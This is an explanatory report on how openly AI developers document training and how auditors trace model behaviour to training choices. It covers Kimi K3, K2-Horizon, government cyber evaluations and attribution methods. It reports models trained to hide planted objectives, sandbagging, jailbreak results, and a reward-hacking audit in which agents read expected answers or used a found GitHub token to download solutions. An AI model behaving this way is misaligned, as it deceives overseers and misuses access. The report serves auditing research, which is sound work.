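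Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning (RL) on a very large scale. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, an article by the journalist 许 (Xu, 2026) on how Moonshot pauses and resumes long tasks, cites figures from the technical report. During training and evaluation, Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 images (templates with an operating system and software already installed), or about 34 sandboxes per image. The figures suggest a very wide range of software environments, but they don't show what the model had to do in them or what earned it a reward.

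Publishing AgentENV only partly closes this gap. Other developers can use it to run agents in isolated virtual machines, freeze those machines while waiting for the model's output, and copy them to try alternatives. An auditor could build useful tests with it, but could not tell from the software whether Moonshot's training tasks rewarded careful work or deleting the failing tests, because the same sandbox can run both kinds of task.

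Xu writes that Moonshot calls K3 an open-weight model, and that K3's training data, reward models and complete training pipeline are not all public. Xu doesn't itemize what remains unpublished. An inventory by Diogenes, in the study notes *Kimi K3*, is consistent with this account. Diogenes checked each component of the release against its public page and counted six engineering repositories under permissive licenses, including the attention software, the communication library and the sandbox platform. K3 itself wrote two of the six, which Diogenes describes as demonstrations rather than products. The repositories would considerably help a company training its own large model, but they would be of little help to someone trying to explain why K3 gives a particular answer.

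Some tasks take minutes and others take hours, so waiting for every attempt to finish would hold up Moonshot's whole training run. Xu explains that once a preset share of attempts has finished, the training system pauses the rest, updates the model and resumes the paused attempts first in the next round. It restores the conversation, the model's cached calculations and the sandbox so that the agent continues from the same point.

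Two successive versions of the model can therefore contribute to the same attempt, with the earlier version choosing a strategy and the later one carrying it out. If the attempt earned a high reward, an auditor would need to know where the pause fell to work out which decisions training had reinforced. To reproduce the run, an outsider would also need the preset share, because it determines how often attempts are split between versions. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot keeps unfinished work instead of discarding it, which should reduce any bias toward short attempts.

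### K2-Horizon

The K2 Team publishes much more than DeepSeek or Moonshot. In the introduction to *K2-Horizon*, the team writes that it releases "the training data" for all six models, but for mid- and post-training it provides only the pipelines. One of the five pretraining datasets, a 159-gigabyte set, contains instruction-following examples in the style of SFT data. Outsiders can therefore read some of the text that taught the models to act as assistants, but only the part used in pretraining.

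The unreleased part is large. Mid-training covered about 1.9 trillion tokens. The final round of SFT for the largest model covered another 330 billion, possibly counting some examples more than once. That round took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training, and RL took the other 4.7.

An outsider could recreate K2-Horizon's data more closely for some pipelines than for others. For chemistry and general science, one of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, played both a student and a teacher. The student attempted a question, and the teacher, which had the reference answer, gave hints until it judged the response correct and complete. This produced 565,699 dialogues. A second run would use the same public questions and reference answers, so the new dialogues would probably resemble the old ones, apart from their wording and the student's mistakes.

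In the simulated research community, ten AI researchers shared a world where they could publish papers, trade favors, pay one another for co-authorship or promotion, and compete for attention from a simulated public. A researcher could win through public engagement, credit for papers, credit for improving existing methods, or money. Kimi K3 played the researchers, the referee, the public and the game master who applied the rules. The world kept changing while each agent was thinking, so a small difference in timing could make a second run turn out differently.

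The team took about 35,000 records, or 0.73 billion tokens, from 380 runs and used them in mid-training. If K2-Horizon promoted itself or traded favors when working with other agents, these records would be an obvious place to look for the cause. Rerunning the simulation would show what kind of behavior it tends to produce, but not which episodes the model was trained on or how many of those ended with someone buying a co-authorship.

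The team's scoring rules are easier to recover. For tasks in which an agent improves an existing method, the reward is

R = (m − b) / (t − b),

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where *m* is the agent's result, *b* the starting result and *t* the target. (The formula is reversed for measures where lower is better.) An agent that raises a score from 60 to 75 against a target of 80 earns 0.75. It earns nothing for making the method worse and nothing extra for beating the target. Before using a task, the team runs a reference solution to confirm that the task is solvable, has a model attempt it four times to measure its difficulty, and reviews the attempts for ambiguous instructions and faulty verifiers. An auditor can examine a rule like this for loopholes without having the original tasks.

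The K2 Team also has information that outsiders cannot recover by regenerating the data. It used both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to generate data-science examples from tasks built on Kaggle competitions, and it kept a link from each record to the dataset, model and attempt it came from. Someone with those links could check whether a bad habit came mainly from one of the two models. An outsider who regenerated the data would know which model wrote each new example, but not which model wrote each example used in training.

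### Undisclosed teachers behind fully open models

Because the K2 Team names the models that wrote K2-Horizon's training examples, an auditor who finds a fault in K2-Horizon can look for the same fault in those models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are both downloadable. If one of them behaves the same way, K2-Horizon may well have inherited the fault. But the auditor could not then trace the fault to its source in that model's own training. Moonshot has not fully published K3's SFT data and reward models. DeepSeek has barely described V4-Flash's SFT data, and it has not published its rubrics or disclosed the instructions it gave its annotators.

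A fully open release can thus disclose its own training and still depend on a model whose training is not open. In K2-Horizon's simulated research community, Kimi K3 both wrote and refereed the papers, so it helped decide which behavior succeeded as well as providing behavior to imitate. The records date from August 20, five weeks after Moonshot launched K3, so one company's model can start to shape another's within weeks.

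The K2 Team rejects any SFT record in which the model that wrote it identifies itself as a model other than K2-Horizon. This is a sensible way to keep K2-Horizon from introducing itself as Kimi, for example, but it also removes one of the clearest signs of where the text came from. Little is lost here because the K2 Team discloses its teacher models. If a developer applied the same filter without naming its teachers, outsiders would have less evidence of which models wrote the text.

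The Allen Institute publishes the SFT responses for OLMo 3, so an auditor can search them for flattery, count the examples and find the matching prompts. Some of the responses come from models whose training is undisclosed, so the auditor cannot learn why those models answered as they did. With K2-Horizon, an auditor can question the teacher models but cannot read the responses they wrote for the student, and so has to guess which prompts would bring out a fault. Faulty examples are therefore usually easier to find with OLMo 3.

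NVIDIA has also released post-training data for its Nemotron 3 Nano model, and other researchers have already trained on it. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a study of distillation methods, describes training Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base on NVIDIA's public SFT datasets and then on its public mix of RL tasks. The resulting RL mixture had 77,470 samples: 22,056 in mathematics, 19,169 in coding, 19,670 in science and 16,575 in following instructions. Each group has named sources. For instance, the instruction-following prompts draw on WildChat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

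This is good evidence that NVIDIA's files are usable, and the named sources let an auditor trace a prompt back another step. It doesn't show that NVIDIA released everything that went into Nemotron 3 Nano, because the researchers were building a 4-billion-parameter teacher for their own experiments and had no need to reproduce NVIDIA's model. They also started from another company's base model, so their teacher's post-training is well documented, but they did not control its pretraining.

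### Human preference data

None of DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and K2-Horizon comes with a full set of human preference judgments and the instructions given to the raters. This is partly because developers keep such data private, and partly because they seem to rely on it less. DeepSeek replaced most human preference data with rubrics and self-grading, and K2-Horizon's RL depends on verifiers that score outcomes.

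K2-Horizon uses preference pairs in its models of 3.7 and 7 billion parameters to discourage repetition rather than to capture human preferences. Long training on extended tasks had made these small models prone to repeating themselves in endless loops. The team collected examples of this from the models' own output, built preference pairs from them and trained briefly on the pairs. Outsiders can produce similar pairs from the published checkpoints. An entry for "preference data" in a model's documentation could refer to something like this or to thousands of hours of human judgment, and an auditor would need to ask quite different questions in each case.

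The instructions given to human raters help explain what their preferences mean. A rater who picks the friendlier of two answers may have been following a rule about tone, or may just have liked that answer more. If a model judges the answers instead, the rubric and the judge's weights take the place of those instructions. The shift toward model judges could in principle make training easier to trace, because a developer can publish a rubric without exposing raters' personal information. DeepSeek has described its judge but not published the rubrics.

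### Safety training

Developers disclose least about safety training, the part of post-training that safety auditors would ask about first. The contents list of *DeepSeek-V4* has headings for tests of Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but none for safety. For R1, DeepSeek had at least described a final round of RL for helpfulness and harmlessness. For V4, it replaced the previous model's mixed RL stage with distillation from specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* gives mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following as examples of the specialists' domains. There may also have been a specialist for harmlessness, but the description of the pipeline does not mention one.

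Moonshot tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to ArXivIQ's summary, the model found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software but failed to produce a working exploit in 75% of the tests that involved gaining higher privileges through an operating system's kernel. These results help an auditor judge what K3 could do if misused, but not whether Moonshot trained it to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The summary describes no separate post-training step for such refusals.

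*K2-Horizon* has a full section on safety tests, covering both conversation and agent work, but its overview of how the K2 Team built the models mentions safety only as a check at the end. The team trained RL specialists in five domains: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with abstention. Abstention, which means declining to answer when the model should not attempt a question, comes closest to safety training. If K2-Horizon refuses to help with a cyberattack, it may have learned to do so from examples written by Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose developers have not explained how they taught those models to refuse.

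## Do training records help auditors find problems?

Training records probably help auditors find hidden problems, but no published experiment appears to have measured how much the records help an auditor who already has the weights. The closest is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what its makers had trained it to do.

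### The hidden-objectives experiment

The researchers first taught the model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors and hide that it was doing so. The three teams that discovered this objective could examine both the weights and the training data, while the fourth team, which did not, could only send the model prompts. The successful teams searched the training data, but they also used prompting attacks and interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's activations, so the data was one of several ways to find the objective.

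Four teams are too few to show that access made the difference. If access had no effect and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the prompt-only team. No team had only the weights or only the data, so the result can't separate their effects. Auditors of open-weight models usually have the weights without the data, a situation the experiment didn't test. The objective was also planted through documents written specifically to teach it, which would probably look suspicious to anyone who came across them. Ordinary preference data that slightly favors agreeable answers is much harder to spot.

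### Later auditing benchmarks

Later work has tested more models and used AI agents instead of human teams, which lets an audit be repeated many times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behavior, they trained some models on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in all. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

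| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue* | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages the model wrote as if it were the user* | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words the tool supplied* | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus activations steered toward honesty | 22.3% |

*A second model wrote a varied set of prompts for these tools.

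None of the tools gave the agent training data, so the benchmark measures how much an auditor can find without training records. The three best tools did not use the model's internals, but they do require control over its exact input text. Anyone who runs downloaded weights has that control, but users of a commercial service often don't.

One case shows why the training data might have helped. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and the agent rarely noticed this by chatting with them. When a tool made these models write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because their training conversations had contained such users. With that clue, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The agent had in effect recovered a fragment of the training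 data, and an auditor with the original transcripts would probably have seen the pattern quickly.

That would still be weak evidence about real audits, because half of those transcripts demonstrated the planted behavior, and no developer's post-training data is so concentrated on one fault. A fair test would hide the examples among a very large number of ordinary ones, then give some agents the weights, some the data and some both. Sheshadri and colleagues published their training data and their models, so other researchers could build such a test.

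A training record can also help an auditor decide how much to trust an audit that finds nothing. Across all tools, the agent identified the behavior in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned it from documents and had the milder training against confession. It did so in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned it from transcripts and had the stronger training, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on that group. Finding nothing in a model trained like the hardest group is weak evidence that it is safe, but an auditor without records may not know how the model was trained.

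More information sometimes made the agent worse at finding problems. With records of earlier test conversations, it caught excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. It relied on the records and explored less on its own. In another case, the agent failed to discover that the model was cheating on programming tests, even though an interpretability tool had pointed to features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger agent might do better. But an auditor who receives several trillion tokens of training data has the same problem on a much larger scale, and needs a way to search the data and some idea of what to look for.

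### Government tests of Chinese models

Government auditors have mostly worked without training records. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It also reproduced two of the developer's published scores to rule out errors in its setup.

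These evaluations have shown a good deal about how models behave. NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for US reference models. GLM-5.2 did better in some respects. It refused most malicious cyber requests, even under a jailbreak, and none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked it while it worked as an agent. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building software exploits step by step.

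The refusal results have several possible explanations. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse single questions with an obviously malicious purpose, but left refusals out of its agent training. It may have deliberately allowed exploit development because defenders need it too. Or the model may have learned its refusals from another company's model that refused and allowed the same kinds of requests. Each explanation would call for a different response from the developer. Because CAISI set out to measure capabilities, security and safeguards rather than explain them, its results are compatible with all of these explanations.

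The hijacking result raises a similar question, because Z.ai could have trained the model on those same public attacks. Instead of asking for records, CAISI tested this by having an automated system develop new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed US ones. Its robustness therefore seems to extend beyond the published attacks, whatever Z.ai trained it on.

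CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers matched. They matched about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. The model may have absorbed these positions from Chinese web text during pretraining, or Moonshot may have added them in post-training with Chinese prompts. Developers building on the model would want to know which, since the source might affect how hard the positions are to remove. Checkpoints from before and after each stage would help identify the source.

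The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to raising a question about training. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the US frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, V4 scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and has kept private, they scored 44% and 60%. V4 may have been trained on material resembling the public test, but PortBench also sets a different kind of task, and V4 may be worse at it. CAISI's results show that the public scores gave too favorable an impression of V4, but they don't show why.

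The newest detailed evaluation, a joint assessment by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 completed 17 steps on average and the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack. The assessment does not explain the results, although a headline in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might account for the gap.

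Researchers at the security company Graphistry similarly suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Two weeks later, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 compared it with both US models but did not address the allegation. Similar scores could not have settled whether GLM-5.2 was distilled, because two developers can reach the same score through different training methods.

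A newer model has since overtaken both. NIST identified a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The model is probably GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

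### Random rewards and Qwen

A dispute over Alibaba's Qwen models shows how missing records can mislead researchers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model initially solved 49.4% of them. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. But rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution also raised it, by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers by coin flip raised it by 21.4.

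These rewards rarely helped other model families. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that train models with very little information about the right answers. Both produced large gains on Qwen but often none on other models. Many researchers had tested new training methods mainly or only on Qwen, so some of their apparent advances may have reflected a peculiarity of Qwen models.

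One of three main explanations, from Shao and colleagues, is that training strengthened a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and answers with code were more often correct than those without it. After training with the faulty rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers. Without any such training, making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

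It is less obvious how a coin flip could strengthen anything. The proposed answer involves clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the model. For each token, the algorithm computes

r = p_new / p_old,

the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips it to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Under random rewards, the average push on the token is zero inside that range, upward below it and downward above it. Take ε = 0.2. A token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before the downward push began, which is impossible, so on average it only ever gets pushed up. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can go either way. Random rewards would then favor whatever the model was already likely to write. In a revised version of the paper from February 2026, Shao and colleagues made this their main explanation.

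Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accepted the point about clipping but thought the likely tokens were memorized answers. They suspected contamination, meaning that the test problems had been in Qwen's pretraining data. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a set of problems published after the model, it completed none exactly.

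Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. *Spurious Rewards* hints at the same pattern in its results on a 2025 competition whose questions postdated all the models. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which studied the model's internal activations, supported the memorization account and reported the same contamination pattern in the later Qwen3-8B.

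Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagreed with both accounts in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful by itself. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen's mathematics models could not explain. They argue that stronger models can benefit from random rewards even without contamination.

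Part of the gain may also come from a poorly measured baseline. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when problems were given in the official chat format, so some of the improvement came from the model adapting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model's score with a standard prompt.

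As of October 2026, the question was still open, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the research on faulty rewards. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so their results are hard to compare.

Qwen's pretraining data would settle part of this. Auditors could search it to see whether MATH-500 was included, how often, and whether worked solutions or Python code came with the problems. Without the data, Wu and colleagues had to infer contamination from the model's ability to finish sentences. Finding the problems in the data would not prove that memorization caused the gains, though. The data also would not resolve the argument about clipping, which concerns an algorithm that anyone can study without Alibaba's help.

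The case suggests that partial records can mislead safety auditors. In the Qwen experiments, the reward was random, and much of the explanation probably lay in pretraining. If a developer published every detail of a reinforcement learning run but nothing about pretraining, an auditor who saw a behavior become more common during the run would naturally look for the cause in the reward.

### When behavioral tests are enough

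Anyone deciding whether to deploy a model can arguably do without training records. A hospital or a bank needs to know what the model will do, and tests measure that directly, on the model people will use. Training records describe what the developer intended or did, and may be incomplete or wrong. If GLM-5.2 helps to build exploits when asked, a company can decide to keep it away from sensitive systems without knowing how it learned the skill.

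This argument is strongest for dangerous capabilities. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. Security teams can plan around the current gap whatever its cause. Where a model's refusals came from also matters less to them when attackers can remove those refusals, which the House Homeland Security Committee estimates takes a few thousand dollars of computing. Behavioral tests also work well for comparing two candidate models on a known task, or for checking whether an update has made a particular fault worse.

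The argument is weaker when the test may be compromised. A model that has memorized a benchmark will look more capable than it is, so auditors need either the training data or fresh, private tests such as PortBench. A model may also deliberately underperform when it detects a test (known as sandbagging). Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which prompting alone was not enough to identify sandbagging models. If sandbagging is a realistic possibility, a low score on a dangerous-capability test is not enough to justify deployment. Auditors of open-weight models can also examine the weights, and training records might show whether anything in the data or rewards encouraged sandbagging.

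Behavioral tests also cover only the situations that someone thought to try. The agent in *AuditBench* rarely discovered the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers by chatting because it had no reason to mention Anthropic. A list of training prompts could have given it a reason. This limitation matters most for behavior that appears only with particular users, topics or languages, because a deployer could run thousands of tests without triggering it.

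A test result applies only to the model tested, and people often modify open-weight models. If a company fine-tunes GLM-5.2 for customer service, it can test the modified model, but it can't use the old results to predict which faults to expect. The developer can't use them to decide what to change in the next version either. Both tasks require knowing what caused the behavior, and finding that out usually takes training records or experiments that retrain the model with one part of the training changed.

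## How can a behavior be traced to a training choice?

An auditor can link a behavior to part of a model's training in six main ways. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they can prove.

| Method | Records it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training text | The text from every stage | Which documents contain the model's wording |
| Compare checkpoints | Checkpoints from before and after each stage | When the behavior appeared |
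| Estimate the influence of single examples | Weights and training examples | Which examples probably pushed the model toward the behavior |
| Score data for a trait | Weights and training examples | Which examples or datasets lean toward the trait |
| Examine the reward model | The reward model or rubric, and the training settings | Which behavior earned high scores |
| Retrain with one ingredient changed | Starting checkpoint, data, code and settings | Whether that ingredient changed the rate of the behavior |

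The order is rough because a checkpoint comparison gives firm evidence about a whole training stage, while an influence score gives an uncertain estimate of one training example's effect.

### Searching the training text

The quickest method is to look for the model's words in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, only 1.6 billion of which are post-training data. The tool looks up phrases in an alphabetical index of the whole text, much as a reader looks up words in a dictionary. It finds the longest passages of a reply that occur word for word in the data, keeps the rarest ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Tracing a reply takes an average of 4.46 seconds on one server with 40 terabytes of fast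 disk.

When OLMo solved a competition mathematics problem, the tool found one line of the model's calculation in the post-training data. A match like this gives an auditor a place to start, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as the cause of the reply. The model could have learned the same step from thousands of other documents with different wording.

Exact matching also misses reworded copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. Flattery is even harder to search for because it has no fixed wording. A search for "great question" would return many harmless examples and miss replies that flattered the user by abandoning a correct answer.

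### Comparing checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints takes little more work than running the same test several times, but a missing checkpoint can reverse the result. Yang and colleagues measured how often SmolLM3 gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The base model did so 65.9% of the time and the SFT checkpoint 53.4%, so an auditor with only those two would conclude that training had reduced the fault. But the rate was 24.5% at the checkpoint between them, from the end of mid-training, which means SFT had more than doubled it.

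*K2-Horizon* includes a more detailed comparison, using its largest model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests an agent in a live computer terminal. The model passed 37.8% of attempts after mid-training, 46.1% after RL and merging, and 70.2% on release, after a final round of SFT. The K2 Team also counted attempts in which the agent got stuck in a loop, trying to interrupt or close something for at least five turns in a row. This happened in 12.9% of attempts after mid-training, 11.6% after RL and merging, and under 1% from the first phase of SFT onward. RL made the loops only slightly rarer, but it cut the share of turns inside them that exactly repeated the previous commands from 61.8% to 0.3%.

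The team found a likely explanation in the training data. In the SFT examples for this type of terminal, the agent waited in 70.1% of the turns that followed unchanged output. In the terminal data from the last stage of mid-training, it waited in none of 446 such turns. By release, nearly all the commands the model repeated were waits.

This is a good explanation because both the timing and the data support it. But the team doesn't report a training run without the terminal examples, so other SFT data may have contributed. Outsiders can repeat the tests on the released checkpoints, but they can't recount the waits in the SFT data because it isn't public.

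The K2 Team also audited the released model for reward hacking, which means passing a test without solving the task as intended. The model attempted 89 tasks eight times each and passed 500 of the 712 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed those passes and flagged 24 of them (4.8%), all on ten tasks. Counting them as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. In eight of the flagged passes, the model had read the expected answer in a setup file, and in four it had downloaded the benchmark's own solution. GPT-5.6 Sol also flagged all four passing transcripts that contained the word "Jackpot".

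In one of those four, the agent found a GitHub access token in its environment, located the task in a public repository and downloaded the solution. This resembles the access-token accident in the team's own training sandboxes. If agents ever earned rewards that way during RL, they could have learned to look for tokens. The audit covered only the released model, so it can't show whether RL taught this behavior, but anyone could run the same audit on the public checkpoints from before and after RL.

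### Estimating the influence of single examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's behavior would change if its developer retrained it without one example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z).

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output to be explained, such as a flattering reply, and θ\* is the model's final weights. L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text high probability. The gradient ∇L(θ\*, z) measures how the loss on z would change with a small change in each weight. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse gives more importance to weight changes that barely raise that average loss. A large positive result means that training on z also made z′ more likely.

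A toy model with two weights shows why the Hessian matters. Suppose the gradients are (2, 1) for z and (1, −1) for z′. Multiplying them term by term and adding the results gives 2 − 1 = 1, so training on z seems to make z′ more likely. But if the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, the Hessian correction divides the first term by four. The influence becomes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training on z seems to make z′ less likely.

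Nobody can compute H exactly for a large language model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. And an example may have almost no influence by itself because hundreds of others teach the same thing.

To test whether the method works anyway, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with and without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical feature or mentioned a particular fact. They then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. On average the top-scoring examples were relevant, but many did not contain the feature or fact itself. Earlier work by Ruis and colleagues, which they cite, found documents supporting a factual answer among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. The scores can also be unstable. *Bayesian Influence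 Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that EK-FAC, a leading approximation, sometimes gave different results when rerun with the same settings.

Influence scores have had some success on post-training data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to a broad set of test questions were then harmful or otherwise misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence lowered it to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each condition, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance differences between runs.

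The scores were informative, but even a well-chosen fifth of the data accounted for only about five points. The most influential examples also differed between OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, so an auditor should compute the scores on the model under investigation itself.

### Scoring data for a trait

An auditor worried about a general trait can look for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to it, known as a persona vector. Researchers can extract one automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They can then score each training example by its projection difference,

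d = (a_train − a_base) · v,

where v is the persona vector, a_train is the model's average activation on the training response, and a_base is its average activation on the response it would have written itself. A large positive d means that the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response, so training on it should strengthen the trait. This can catch examples that look harmless to a reader.

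The vector itself needs checking. Yang and colleagues tested a closely related sycophancy direction by adding it to each model's activations on 20 test prompts. Judged sycophancy rose by 26.5 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in OLMo 3, although subtracting the direction from OLMo 3 lowered its score by 11. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the datasets' scores may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

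*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, provides a stronger test by tracing a fault that nobody had planted. Before preference training, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests even when they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Afterward, it often complied. The researchers built a vector from the difference between the two checkpoints' replies to 150 such prompts and used it to rank all 378,000 preference pairs. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer typically complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused.

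They then repeated the preference training with different data. Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful replies by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78% but slightly reduced mathematics performance. Twenty models had written the answers, and dropping the data from the four worst cut the rate by 84%. Once the vector existed, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with about $320 for an influence-style method and $500 for a language model to read every pair. The most effective fix required knowing which model wrote each answer, which developers could easily leave out of a release.

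Auditors can also screen preference data without knowing which fault to look for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used an interpretability tool to list the concepts that most reliably separate preferred from rejected answers. They applied the tool to Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3, and found that training on this data made models easier to jailbreak. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports the same problem with the Tülu 3 preference data. Developers trying to build good models made both datasets, so such faults can evidently arise by accident. Ai2 (the Allen Institute) points out that the analysis required the preference pairs, intermediate checkpoints, recipes and evaluations.

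### Examining what training rewards

An auditor who has the reward model can write pairs of answers that differ only in whether they flatter the user, and compare the scores it gives them. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that both people and preference models often favor well-written sycophantic answers.

The training settings determine how much such a bias matters. Bhalla and colleagues give the ideal result of training with a reward as

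π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, π\* is the same probability after training, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. If a flattering answer scores 0.2 more than a plain one and β is 0.1, training should multiply the odds of the flattering answer, relative to the plain one, by e², or about 7.4. If β is 0.4, the factor is only about 1.6. An auditor who has the reward model but not β can't tell which factor to expect.

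Real training does not reach this ideal, so the result is a prediction that the auditor should compare with the checkpoints. RL may also find high-scoring answers that no auditor thought to write. If the developer used a model that grades against a rubric instead of a reward model, the same test works on that grader, as long as the auditor has its weights and the rubric.

### Retraining with one ingredient changed

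Retraining a model can show that a part of its training mattered, as it did in Goodfire's study, but it is much less reliable for ruling a part out, at least when the change is to delete data.

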